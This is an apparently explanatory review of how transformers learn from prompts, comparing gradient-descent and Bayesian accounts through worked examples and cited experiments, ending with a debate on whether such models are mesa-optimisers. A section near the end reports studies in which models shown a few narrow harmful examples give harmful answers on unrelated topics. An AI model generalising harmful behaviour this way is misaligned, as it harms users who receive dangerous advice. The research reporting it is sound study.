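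In a version with two weights, where the first is either 3 or −3, the only demonstration might be (2, 1) → 5. If the first weight is 3, the second must be −1, which is an ordinary value. If the first is −3, the second must be 11, which is practically impossible. The Bayesian answer is therefore (3, −1), while gradient descent from zero, the average of the training weights, gives (2, 1). For the query (0, 1), the Bayesian weights predict −1 and the gradient descent weights predict 1. The weights implied by the transformer's answers were almost identical to the Bayesian ones, however many demonstrations it had. To match them, a gradient learner would have to use the demonstrations to choose its starting point and then keep the first weight fixed.

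### Few steps

Even with plenty of demonstrations, gradient descent is slowest along directions in which the inputs vary little. After $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, it has recovered a share $1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^K$ of the weight along a direction of variance $\lambda$. With a learning rate of 1, it recovers the weight along a direction of variance 1 in a single step, but along a direction of variance 0.01 it recovers only about 10% in ten steps and needs 69 to reach half. Raising the learning rate helps little, because above 2 the weight in the direction of variance 1 diverges. If each layer takes one step, depth therefore limits what the learner can learn, and even GPT-3's 96 layers would recover only 62% of the weight in the low-variance direction.

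This bias is easy to miss on ordinary queries. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and the model has learned (1, 0.1) because the second input has variance 0.01. For a typical query such as (1, 0.1), the model predicts 1.01 when the true value is 1.1, but for the query (0, 1) it predicts 0.1 when the true value is 1. A good test therefore uses queries that are unusually large along low-variance directions and checks whether the error shrinks as the model gets deeper.

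Stopping early is often sensible when labels are noisy. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ causes an expected squared error of about $\sigma^2/(N\lambda)$ in a weight that least squares estimates from $N$ demonstrations, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the inputs along that weight's direction. This error is a hundred times larger for a direction of variance 0.01 than for one of variance 1. Ridge regression has much the same effect as early stopping. With a penalty of 0.1 on the average loss, it recovers 91% of the weight along the direction of variance 1 and 9% along the direction of variance 0.01. A model that neglects low-variance directions may therefore be taking a few gradient steps or applying a penalty, and the effect of depth is better evidence of which it is doing.

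Newton's method weakens this bias but still learns the high-variance direction first. Its $k$ rounds achieve as much as $2^k$ steps of plain gradient descent. It recovers 8% of the weight along the direction of variance 0.01 after three rounds, and 72% after seven. GD++, the variant of gradient descent that fitted the multi-layer models of von Oswald and colleagues, also weakens the bias.

Preconditioning with the inverse of the input covariance, the matrix of the inputs' variances and correlations, can remove the difference in learning speed between directions. Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer linear transformers on inputs whose variances along five directions were 1, 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and 1. Three steps of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 would recover only 18% of the weight along the direction with the least variance. During training, the transformers' matrices approached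 multiples of the inverse covariance and came no closer to plain gradient descent. In this experiment the true weights tended to be larger where the inputs varied less, so every direction mattered equally for the answers, and learning the slow directions faster would reduce the training error.

A complete transformer also shows a hint of the few-steps bias. Garg and colleagues trained their model on inputs with equal variances, then gave it prompts in which the variance along the $i$-th direction was proportional to $1/i^2$, so the largest variance was 400 times the smallest. The model did about as well as least squares for the first 10 demonstrations, but then its error levelled off, whereas least squares reaches zero error at 20. A limited number of steps would produce this pattern, but it could have other causes, because networks often do badly on unfamiliar inputs.

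### The step that training builds in

A single layer of linear attention has to make do with one step. An earlier section explained that the best such layer takes a preconditioned gradient step. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* gives the exact prediction after training on noise-free prompts with $N$ demonstrations each. For a new prompt with $M$ demonstrations, it is

$$\hat y = x_q^\top\, \Gamma^{-1} \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\Big), \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda}{N}\, I$$

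where $\Lambda$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda$ is the sum of their variances.

The form of $\Gamma$ follows from a short calculation. Let $S = \frac1N\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ be the covariance in one training prompt. Since $y_i = w^\top x_i$, the bracket in the prediction equals $S w$ for that prompt, and the layer needs one matrix $A$ that turns $Sw$ back into something close to $w$. On average $S$ equals $\Lambda$, which suggests $A = \Lambda^{-1}$. But $S$ fluctuates from prompt to prompt, and a large $A$ amplifies the fluctuations. When every direction of $w$ is equally likely, the matrix with the lowest expected squared error is

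$$A = \mathbb{E}[S]\;\mathbb{E}[S^2]^{-1}$$

For Gaussian inputs, $\mathbb{E}[S^2] = (1+\frac1N)\Lambda^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}\Lambda}{N}\Lambda$, and the product is $\Gamma^{-1}$.

Take two inputs with variances 1 and 0.01 and training prompts of 10 demonstrations. The trace term is 1.01/10 = 0.101, so the diagonal entries of $\Gamma$ are 1.1 + 0.101 = 1.201 and 0.011 + 0.101 = 0.112. On average, the layer recovers the variance divided by the matching entry, which is about 83% of the first weight and 9% of the second. With longer training prompts the shares rise:

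| Demonstrations per training prompt | Share recovered, variance 1 | Share recovered, variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 9% |
| 100 | 98% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 91% |

A plain gradient step that recovered 83% of the first weight would recover less than 1% of the second. The preconditioner thus reduces the bias towards high-variance directions, but much of it remains when training prompts are short. Ahn and colleagues describe the trace term as a regulariser that helps prevent fitting noise and is stronger when there are few demonstrations.

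The safeguard depends on $N$, the length of the training prompts, not on $M$, the length of the prompt at hand. A layer trained on 10 demonstrations still recovers only 83% and 9% when given a thousand, even though a thousand exact demonstrations determine the rule. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett show that the layer's excess error over the best linear rule has two parts, one that shrinks like $1/M$ and one that shrinks like $1/N^2$, so lengthening the prompt removes only the first.

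One could test this by giving a model prompts longer than any in its training data. When Zhang, Frei and Bartlett did so with GPT-2-style transformers, the error rose sharply beyond the training length. They suspect an unrelated cause, namely that the embeddings for the extra positions had never been trained and so were still random. This makes the test hard to interpret in a full transformer unless the model handles position in another way.

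### Inputs unlike those in training

Since $\Gamma$ is fixed, trouble follows when the inputs in a prompt vary more or less than the training inputs did. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett consider prompts in which every input, including the query, is $c$ times its usual size. The prompt's covariance is then $c^2$ times as large. With long prompts in training and at test, the layer's prediction is

$$\hat y \;\approx\; x_q^\top \Lambda^{-1}\,(c^2\Lambda)\, w \;=\; c^2\, x_q^\top w$$

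If the inputs are twice as large as usual, an example of covariate shift, the layer outputs four times the correct value, while least squares would make no error.

The same layer handles other changes well. Its prediction is proportional to the labels, so tripling the rule's weights correctly triples the prediction. If the rule is not linear, the layer approximates the best linear one. In a long prompt, even an unusual query reduces accuracy only a little, as long as the demonstrations have the usual covariance.

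If the learning rate is fixed, changing the scale of the inputs should therefore increase the error much more than changing the scale of the weights. Garg and colleagues tested both changes on their 12-layer transformer with 40 demonstrations. Its error on ordinary prompts was 0.0006.

| Scale factor | Error with rescaled inputs | Error with rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.0012 |
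| 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.0278 |

The deep model shows the asymmetry, but it is far more robust than a single layer, which would answer with nine times the correct value if the inputs were scaled up by a factor of 3. The deep model must therefore get some information about the scale of the inputs from the prompt. Its errors still show that its algorithm is not least squares.

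An obvious remedy is to vary the covariance during training. For a single layer, this fails. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett draw the variance of each input afresh for every prompt, from an exponential distribution with mean 1. With long prompts, the layer recovers a share $a\lambda$ of a weight whose input has variance $\lambda$, where $a$ is the same for all prompts. Training minimises the average of $\lambda(a\lambda - 1)^2$, which gives

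$$a = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]} = \frac{2}{6} = \frac13$$

On average, the layer predicts a third of the right answer. It gets the weight right only when the variance is 3, because prompts with large variances dominate the squared error and keep the step size small. Training reaches the global optimum in this case, but that optimum is poor because one fixed matrix cannot suit every prompt.

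Deeper models benefit more from training on random covariances. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett trained GPT-2-style transformers on 20 inputs with either fixed or random covariances. Those trained on a fixed covariance worked on random covariances of moderate size, but failed when the variances were four or nine times as large. Training on random covariances improved results at high variances, but the models still did worse than least squares at nine times the usual variance. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) draws each input's variance uniformly between 0 and 2 for every training prompt, and also reports that the model then handles covariate shift better.

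### Features decide which rules look simple

All these biases are relative to the inputs of the implicit model. In a transformer with perceptrons, those inputs are features that training has fixed, so the smallest-norm fit is the one whose weights on these features have the smallest norm. A rule that looks complicated when written out can be the easiest to learn if one feature already expresses it.

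For example, suppose the prompt contains the demonstrations 0 → 1, 1 → −1 and 2 → 1. The slow wave $\cos(\pi x)$ and the fast wave $\cos(3\pi x)$ both fit them exactly, but at $x = 1/3$ the slow wave gives 0.5 and the fast one gives −1. If the model has both waves as features on the same scale, gradient descent from zero gives each a weight of ½, because they have equal values on the demonstrations, and the model predicts −0.25. If training has made the slow feature three times as large, the smallest-norm fit is nine-tenths slow wave and one-tenth fast wave, and the prediction is 0.35. The larger feature needs a smaller weight to produce the same effect, and its higher variance also means that gradient descent learns it in fewer steps.

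Tripling a feature has the same effect as tripling the expected size of its coefficient in a Bayesian prior. The preference for low frequencies would therefore have to come from training, and Panwar and colleagues found evidence that it does. They trained transformers on functions built from waves of different frequencies and checked which frequencies the models used to fit a prompt. The models preferred low frequencies when these were more common in training, but showed no preference when all frequencies were equally common. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way tend to learn low frequencies first, but in these experiments in-context learning had no such tendency of its own.

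Another experiment by Garg and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a transformer on prompts whose rules were random neural networks with 100 hidden units, then tested it on linear rules. A model with a built-in preference for linear rules should learn these easily, and least squares needs only 20 demonstrations to learn them exactly. The transformer still had an error of 0.34 after 20 demonstrations, 0.05 after 50 and 0.01 after 100. A neural network of the same form as the training rules, fitted to the same demonstrations by a variant of gradient descent, had errors of 0.37, 0.04 and 0.003. The transformer seems to have learned a linear rule as if it were another network of the kind it had seen in training.

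The features and the fitting method can contribute separate biases. *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) constructs a transformer with a fixed set of features whose linear combinations can approximate every function in a broad class. The forward pass fits the coefficients with Lasso. The features determine which functions have small coefficients, and the Lasso penalty biases the fit towards combinations of few features. As with the other constructions, this does not show that training would produce such a model.

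Language models can reorganise their internal representations to reflect the structure behind a prompt, overriding the meanings learned in training. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, analyse this in a framework where the representations converge both as the context grows and from layer to layer. They prove that this double convergence favours smooth, low-frequency representations. The theory also predicts that in-context learning should be robust to high-frequency noise, which their experiments confirm.

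This need not conflict with the wave experiments, where the preference for low frequencies depended on the training data. Panwar and colleagues studied which functions a model fits to its demonstrations, while Yang and colleagues studied the model's internal representations. If an implicit model uses such representations as its features, it could be biased towards smooth rules before any fitting. Nobody has shown this for gradient descent on an implicit model.

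### Causal masking and the last demonstration

In a GPT-style transformer, causal masking stops tokens from attending to later ones, so even the hand-built construction is sensitive to the order of the demonstrations, as an earlier example showed. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, analysed a stack of layers that uses the hand-built gradient-descent matrices under this restriction.

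Each position $j$ then has its own implicit weights $w_j$, fitted to what it can see. As the number of layers grows, these weights settle down and follow a simple rule:

$$w_{j+1} = w_j + \frac{y_{j+1} - w_j^\top x_{j+1}}{\|x_{j+1}\|^2}\; x_{j+1}$$

This is online gradient descent, which takes one step per demonstration using only the error on that demonstration. Each step is sized to fit the newest demonstration exactly, even if this worsens the fit to earlier ones.

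Suppose the true weights are (2, 1) and the demonstrations are (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3. After the first demonstration, the weights are (2, 0). These predict 2 instead of 3 for the second, so the rule adds half of (1, 1), giving (2.5, 0.5). In the reverse order, it arrives at (2, 1.5). Least squares finds (2, 1) in either order, because two exact demonstrations determine two weights. Adding layers to the causal stack doesn't help, because this calculation is already for a stack with unlimited layers.

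The resulting bias favours recent demonstrations. To test for it, one can move a demonstration to the end of the prompt and check whether the model fits it more closely there. Contradictory demonstrations make the effect larger. For example, with one-dimensional inputs and the demonstrations 1 → 2 and then 2 → 2, the final weight is 1, so the answer to the query 3 is 3. Reversing the order changes the weight to 2 and the answer to 6, whereas least squares gives 3.6 in either order.

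More demonstrations may not solve the problem. Ding and colleagues point out that online gradient descent is known to converge to the best solution only if its steps shrink over time, and these steps do not shrink. When the labels are noisy, each update fits the newest label exactly, including its noise, so the noise never averages out. Without noise, the weights can converge, but slowly. If the inputs point in random directions in $d$ dimensions, each demonstration removes on average only $1/d$ of the remaining squared error in the weights.

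Experiments with the hand-built layers matched this analysis. With 16 inputs and 40 noise-free demonstrations, the causal model's error on new queries stayed above 0.1 however many layers it had. The error fell below 0.01 only with more than 100 demonstrations, and convergence was even slower when the inputs were not centred on zero. Ding and colleagues also tested prefix masking, which lets all demonstrations attend to one another. The construction then performs ordinary gradient descent, and its error kept falling as layers were added.

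They also trained 24-layer softmax transformers on the same kind of problem. When all layers shared weights, the error was 0.0086 with prefix masking and 0.19 with causal masking. With separate weights for each layer, the errors were 0.0025 and 0.016. The pattern extended to T5-family language models, which they pretrained from scratch with each kind of mask and then fine-tuned. With five demonstrations on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the largest model scored 39.5% with prefix masking and 30.5% with causal masking, though the smallest scored about the same with either.

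This is good evidence that causal masking makes learning from demonstrations harder. It is much weaker evidence that causal models run online gradient descent, because letting tokens attend to more of the prompt could help almost any algorithm. The analysis also assumes the hand-built matrices, and a causal transformer can do better with others, such as those von Oswald and colleagues constructed for next-token training.

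Trained causal models also seem to learn something better than online gradient descent. The model with separate layers reached an error of 0.016 on the same kind of prompt where the hand-built causal stack could not get below 0.1. The gap is larger for Garg and colleagues' transformer, which also uses causal masking. With 20-dimensional inputs and 40 demonstrations, online gradient descent would leave $(19/20)^{40}$, or about 13%, of the squared error, while their transformer left 0.06%.

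## What biases do language models show when they learn from a prompt?

Pretrained language models are also influenced more by demonstrations near the end of the prompt. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists this recency bias with two others that Zhao and colleagues reported in 2021. Models favour the label that occurs most often among the demonstrations, and they favour answers that are common tokens in general.

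In-context gradient descent would produce the bias towards the majority label. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the implicit model includes a constant term. Three positive demonstrations and one negative have an average label of ½, so the first step from zero raises the constant, which moves the answer to every query towards +1. But a Bayesian learner that estimates how common each label is would make the same shift, so we can't use this bias to tell which procedure a model uses. The preference for common tokens does not depend on the demonstrations and probably comes from the training text.

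### Rough and smooth functions

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, asked what kind of numerical function a language model expects. They drew functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. The kernel of a Gaussian process determines how strongly the function's values at two inputs correlate. For inputs a distance $\delta$ apart and a length scale of 1, the two kernels in the study give correlations of

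$$e^{-\delta^2/2}\ \text{(squared exponential)}, \qquad e^{-\delta}\ \text{(Matérn ½)}$$

At a distance of 0.1, the correlation is 0.995 under the first kernel and 0.905 under the second. Functions from the first kernel are therefore very smooth, while functions from the second are jagged at every scale. With a longer length scale, the correlation extends over greater distances.

The language models were Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. Each prompt listed up to 49 noisy input-output pairs as text, and the model had to write the output for a new input. Akata and colleagues compared its error with that of the optimal prediction for a known Gaussian process,

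$$k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between the demonstrated inputs, $k_*$ those between the query and the demonstrations, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. They also compared it with a simple rule that copies the output of the nearest demonstrated input.

As demonstrations accumulated, the models' errors generally approached the optimal curve and stayed well below the error of the copying rule. The two larger models did about equally well, and better than the smallest. These results don't hold for language models in general. Among the Llama models, only the largest, with 70 billion weights, occasionally beat the copying rule, and the Mistral models did very poorly.

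The formula above is the kernel version of ridge regression, so Bayesian inference and in-context gradient descent with suitable features predict the Qwen result equally well. The result is evidence against the model copying the nearest example, but not against it averaging several nearby examples.

Akata and colleagues identified the models' own bias by calculating how probable each prediction would be under Gaussian processes with different kernels. For functions of one input, the predictions were most likely under Matérn ½ and least likely under the squared exponential, even when the functions were smooth. The models therefore appeared to expect rough functions.

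Akata and colleagues warn that part of this preference is an artefact, because rough kernels produce broader predictive distributions. Suppose two kernels predict the same mean for a query, with a standard deviation of 0.1 under the smooth kernel and 0.5 under the rough one. If the language model's answer is 0.3 from that mean, its log-likelihood is −3.1 under the smooth kernel and −0.4 under the rough one. The rough kernel scores higher only because its predictive distribution is broader. When the researchers replaced the language model with a squared exponential Gaussian process, the method still favoured Matérn ½, even on functions drawn from the squared exponential kernel.

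Their correction adds the same extra variance to every predictive distribution and estimates its size from the pooled errors. In the example, an extra variance of 0.07 changes the scores to −0.22 and −0.49. The smooth kernel now has the better score, although both kernels still give the same expected value, so the corrected score still depends on the width of the distributions.

With the correction, the language models' predictions often fitted smoother kernels better, depending on the functions in the prompt. The preference for short length scales remained, and Akata and colleagues interpret it as a bias towards less predictable functions. The size of this bias is hard to judge. Before the correction, the 8-billion-parameter model's average log-likelihood on smooth functions was −195 at length scale 1 and −6,390 at length scale 8. The second figure implies a root-mean-square error of about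 113 standard deviations, most of which could come from a few extreme predictions.

The apparent preference reversed with more inputs, and the squared exponential fitted best for functions of three or four inputs. This could be another effect of width. In four dimensions, the 8-billion-parameter model's average log-likelihood per prediction was about −0.75 under the squared exponential and −0.88 under Matérn ½. Predictions close to the mean under both kernels would produce such scores, because the narrower distribution would give them a higher likelihood. The prompt also changed, from calling the model a "number predictor" to calling it a "function approximator".

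Akata and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on smooth functions with length scale 8. One method trained them to reproduce the right answers, and the other, reinforcement learning, rewarded them for answers close to the right ones. Both methods reduced the prediction error. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's average log-likelihood under the squared exponential kernel with length scale 8, after 2,000 training steps.

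| Model | On smooth functions | On rough functions |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −6,390 | −5,030 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −3,830 | −5,980 |
| After reinforcement learning | −3,990 | −3,780 |

The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to memorise its training functions while reinforcement learning generalises better. But likelihood can also rise because a model makes fewer very large errors, which is how they explain a similar improvement in a Llama model. On smooth functions, both fine-tuned versions still scored far higher at length scale 1 than at 8, so the ranking of the length scales had not changed.

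The gradient-descent account of in-context learning predicts no general preference for rough or smooth functions, because the model learns its features during training. Fine-tuning could shift the bias by changing those features or, in the Bayesian account, the prior.

### Two rules that fit the same demonstrations

Text classification shows more directly which rule a model follows when several fit the prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used prompts with 16 demonstrations that fitted two rules. In one prompt, every text with label 1 was a positive film review and every text with label 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could depend on sentiment or on topic. The test used 1,200 texts for which the two rules gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

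The table shows how often two versions of GPT-3 followed the first rule in each pair, where 50% means no preference. Davinci is the base model, and text-davinci-002 was trained further to follow instructions. In the entailment task, the standard label indicates whether one sentence follows from another.

| Rules that fit the demonstrations | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment or final punctuation mark | 98% | 99% |
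| Sentiment or topic | 56% | 92% |
| Entailment or genre of the text | 12% | 66% |
| Answer to a question or word overlap with the passage | 41% | 71% |
| Toxicity or race mentioned | 53% | 51% |

Gradient descent started from zero favours the larger feature, as in the earlier example with two waves. It would therefore favour sentiment over punctuation if training had made sentiment the larger feature. A Bayesian learner with a higher prior for sentiment would do the same, so the basic result again does not distinguish between the accounts.

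In another, more informative experiment, Si and colleagues replaced half of the demonstrations with texts on which the two rules disagreed, and labelled these by the less favoured rule. If that rule is punctuation, it matches the label in all sixteen demonstrations, while sentiment matches the label in eight and contradicts it in eight. Sentiment therefore has zero correlation with both the label and punctuation. Gradient descent from zero on these two features would leave the weight on sentiment at zero after any number of steps, however large the sentiment feature is.

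Yet text-davinci-002 followed sentiment on 98% of the test texts. Plain gradient descent from zero cannot explain this, although a version that starts with a large weight on sentiment and takes only small steps could. A Bayesian learner would need an extreme prior to produce the same result. If 10% of labels are wrong under either rule, the demonstrations are $9^8$, or about 43 million, times as probable under the punctuation rule. The learner would have to consider the sentiment rule more than 43 million times as likely in advance, or not consider the punctuation rule at all.

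Task recognition offers a simpler explanation. The model may have recognised the task as review classification and ignored the labels. Half of the labels now gave the wrong sentiment, much like the random labels of Min and colleagues, which barely reduced accuracy. But the model did not ignore the labels for every pair of rules. When the new demonstrations favoured topic over sentiment, the share of answers that followed sentiment fell from 92% to below 1%.

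The choice of label words also affected which feature the model followed. In text-davinci-002, replacing 0 and 1 with words that described the less favoured feature raised the share of answers following that feature by 24 percentage points on average. Changing half of the demonstrations raised the share by 21 points. The meaning of the labels would help a model that uses the prompt to recognise a task, but not one that only fits inputs to arbitrary labels.

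Si and colleagues ran these tests in January 2023, and the preferences they found in two GPT-3 models may not carry over to current models. Among newer work, *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* studies text length, one of the surface features that Si and colleagues set against the standard labels. Si and colleagues leave open how the biases arise from pretraining.

### Interference from earlier examples

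A prompt can also contain demonstrations of two rules, one after the other. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Context Sticks*, using small transformers that they trained from scratch. The linear functions gave a weighted sum of two inputs, and the quadratic functions gave a weighted sum of the inputs' squares, scaled so that the outputs were about as large on average as the linear ones. No training prompt mixed the two kinds of function. In the tests, up to 20 linear demonstrations came before up to 20 quadratic ones, and the query followed the quadratic rule.

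With no linear demonstrations, the error was almost always near zero after more than two quadratic demonstrations. The more linear demonstrations came before the switch, the higher the error was. Additional quadratic demonstrations reduced it, but each one helped less than the last. Switching from quadratic to linear functions produced the same general pattern.

An implicit model that fits the whole prompt at once would show this kind of interference. Suppose that it runs gradient descent to convergence on both the inputs and their squares, with $n_l$ linear and $n_q$ quadratic demonstrations. Since the inputs are Gaussian, they do not correlate with their squares, and the fitted rule is close to a weighted average of the two true rules. As a share of the average squared output, its error on a quadratic query is about

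$$2\left(\frac{n_l}{n_l+n_q}\right)^2$$

This formula ignores chance correlations, which matter in short prompts. As the number of linear demonstrations goes from 2 to 10 to 20, the error with 2 quadratic demonstrations rises from 0.5 to 1.39 to 1.65, so most of the increase comes early. With 20 quadratic demonstrations, the error rises more evenly, from 0.02 to 0.22 to 0.5. Rød and colleagues describe a similar change in the shape of their error curves.

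Online gradient descent, which causal masking produced in the hand-built construction, fits this pattern less well. With this method, each new demonstration overwrites part of the earlier fit, so the length of the linear part would soon stop mattering. But interference is weak evidence for gradient descent in general, since any learner that treats the prompt as a single data set would show it, including a Bayesian learner that assumes one rule per prompt and some noise.

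The order of training tasks also affected how well the models recovered. Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest after a switch to quadratic functions. Models that saw both kinds in random order throughout training recovered least. The first group did much worse after a switch from quadratic to linear functions, probably because they had partly forgotten how to fit linear ones. If such a model fits only the squares of the inputs, linear demonstrations act as noise, and the error in the formula falls by half. The explanation therefore has to include the model's training history as well as its inner procedure.

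These models were not trained on text, but language models also show interference. Rød and colleagues describe an earlier test by Coleman and colleagues, in which the chat model Vicuna-13B answered questions about short stories. It answered every question correctly when each story had its own prompt, but only about 75% when eight stories shared a prompt. Removing old stories helped, but summarising them did not. The interference here is between facts, and a model could confuse the stories without fitting any rule.

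*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies something closer to a conflict between rules. A language model has to infer an arithmetic operator from examples in its prompt, one of which is corrupted. Its performance depends on where the corrupted example appears. The researchers speculate that the model represents both the correct operator and an incorrect one, and sometimes fails to choose the correct one. Ordinary gradient descent on the whole prompt would not produce an effect of position, but causal masking or a general tendency to attend to certain positions could.

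### Narrow harmful examples and broad harm

Eight demonstrations of reckless financial advice fit at least two rules, "give reckless advice about money" and "give reckless advice about everything". A model shows emergent misalignment when it learns from narrow harmful examples and then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers first observed this in fine-tuned models, and Afonin and colleagues later reported it in models given such examples only in a prompt.

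Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether this effect depends on how the examples appear in the prompt. They presented the same harmful answers either as an assistant's replies in a series of demonstrations or as excerpts from documents. A Gemini model gave harmful answers to about 30% of questions on unrelated topics after seeing the demonstrations, but to only 1% after seeing the documents.

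The effect was smaller in a Grok model and absent in several other leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In Gemini, the finance effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened with more, as the model began to refuse.

Liu and colleagues then varied the framing. The documents also led the model to give harmful answers in more than half of cases when the prompt asked it to continue their style and attitude. The same request did not have this effect when the documents contained safe advice. Question-and-answer pairs had no effect when the prompt labelled them as negative examples or as other people's cases.

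The susceptible models therefore seem to have inferred a general manner of answering, but only from text that the prompt presented as behaviour to continue. The basic gradient-descent construction doesn't predict this, because it fits every input-output pair in the context, whatever its heading. For the construction to account for it, earlier layers would have to select which pairs count as demonstrations. The results fit better with the idea that the model recognises a role or a kind of conversation, but Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction following would also explain them. Neither gradient descent nor recognition predicts that the model will follow the broad rule rather than the narrow one.

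Harm seems to spread differently when a model reads examples in a prompt than when it is fine-tuned, which is some evidence that the two processes don't work alike. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on insecure code and measured how harmful their answers to other prompts became. Answers were less harmful the further a prompt's activations lay from those of the training data, and the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.75. When the original models instead read eight harmful demonstrations, the correlation averaged +0.43, though it ranged from about zero to 0.77 between models.

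This seems to be only weak evidence against implicit fine-tuning, because Li and colleagues measured distance from the insecure code in both cases, even though the demonstrations were harmful answers to general questions. It would be fairer to fine-tune a model on the same eight demonstrations and measure all distances from them.

### Training text, tokeniser or learning procedure

A bias in a model's answers can have several sources. The preference for sentiment over punctuation may come from the training text, since people often label reviews as positive or negative but rarely sort them by their last punctuation mark. An apparent preference for rough functions could come partly from how the tokeniser splits text. 9.99 and 10.01 are close in value but differ in every digit, so a model that relies on similar digits may give very different answers for them. The learning procedure can also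 be biased. Gradient descent, for example, makes slow progress along directions in which the inputs vary little.

Researchers can test for an effect of the tokeniser by writing the same problem in different symbols. For example, adding 100 to every input of a numerical function changes the digits but not the function's shape. Ghosh and colleagues did this in their invented-grammar study, writing one grammar in digits, letters or rare tokens. Any difference in results between the versions must come from the symbols or from what the model learned about them in training.

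The influence of training text is harder to remove. Akata and colleagues fine-tuned on chosen data, which showed that training can change a bias but not where the original bias came from. Training small models from scratch gives full control over the data, but these models are less like real language models. Panwar and colleagues took this approach in their wave experiments and traced a preference for low frequencies to the functions used in training.

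*From Copying to Composition* (2026) tests released language models with a new rule in every prompt, which limits the influence of training text because the models can't have memorised the rule. One prompt assigns an ending to each of the words "big", "many" and "one", and an example shows that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um". For "big many wug", combining the endings as the rule requires gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

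The same design could help to test gradient descent. Each prompt shows three of the four combinations of two features and asks for the fourth. Take the last ending, which depends only on the second feature, and code its two options as +1 and −1:

| First feature | Second feature | Last ending |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | +1 |
| A | D | −1 |
| B | C | +1 |
| B | D | ? |

If the implicit model has one weight for each of A, B, C and D, all starting at zero, one gradient step raises the weight for B and lowers the weight for D by the same amount, so the prediction for the missing combination is exactly zero. With a small learning rate, the second step makes the prediction negative, which is correct, and with further steps it approaches −1. A one-step learner would therefore favour neither ending, while one that takes several steps would follow the rule. Combining the endings correctly would rule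 out this one-step version, but it would not prove that a model uses gradient descent, since other methods can do it too.

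## What is the objective, and does the model represent it?

Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimisers, and a mesa-optimiser must have an objective. A model that learns from its prompt has four candidate objectives: the training objective, the fit to the context, the expected error on the query, and a goal about the world outside the prompt.

### Four candidate objectives

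Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training ends, the training objective has no further effect, and the model's output depends only on its internal workings. The trained model also will not minimise the training objective exactly. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), doing so would require a network that can represent any function, a perfect sample of the cases it will meet, and unlimited computing power.

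The best evidence that the objective is to fit the context examples comes from the one-layer linear models, whose weights match the hand-built gradient step. But in noise-free problems such as those of Garg and colleagues, least squares both fits the context and gives the best answer to the query, so good answers don't show which of the two is the objective.

Noise separates the two. With $n$ demonstrations, noise variance $\sigma^2$, and inputs and true weights from a standard Gaussian, the weights with the lowest expected error are roughly

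$$\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}\; w_{\text{least squares}}$$

For 20 demonstrations, the factor is 0.95 if the noise variance is 1 and 0.69 if it is 9. A learner that only fitted the demonstrations would use a factor of 1 in both cases. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) trained models on prompts with varying, unstated noise levels. The models learned to allow for the noise, so their answers are better explained by minimising expected error on the query than by minimising error on the context.

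As in the earlier one-step example, training can tune how far the forward pass lowers the error on the demonstrations without the model calculating an expected error. That calculation would require the distribution of tasks, which the prompt does not contain.

Many predictors minimise expected error in some restricted sense. Gibson and colleagues define all four of their Markov-chain algorithms as Bayes-optimal predictors, each for a particular set of chains and kind of statistic.

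The regression experiments provide no evidence that the models have a goal about the world. The models take in numbers and output a number, and the squared error on the demonstrations is defined only in terms of these numbers.

### A dispute about hard-coded losses

Lawrence Chan summarised von Oswald and colleagues' work on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. In the comments, the researcher davidad called the results "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another commenter defended this claim by citing Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer, arguing that the transformers qualify because they run an optimisation algorithm, gradient descent, on a particular objective, the squared error.

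The commenter nostalgebraist replied that the definition requires the objective to be explicitly represented, and that in these transformers it is not. Some programs can differentiate any function they receive, while others compute one fixed function that happens to be the derivative of another. For example, a program that returns $2x$ computes the derivative of $x^2$, but it can't differentiate $x^3$. Nostalgebraist puts the transformers in the second group, because they contain no logic for taking the gradient of an arbitrary function and nobody could give them a different loss to minimise. They do implement gradient descent on squared error, but only as a single fixed procedure.

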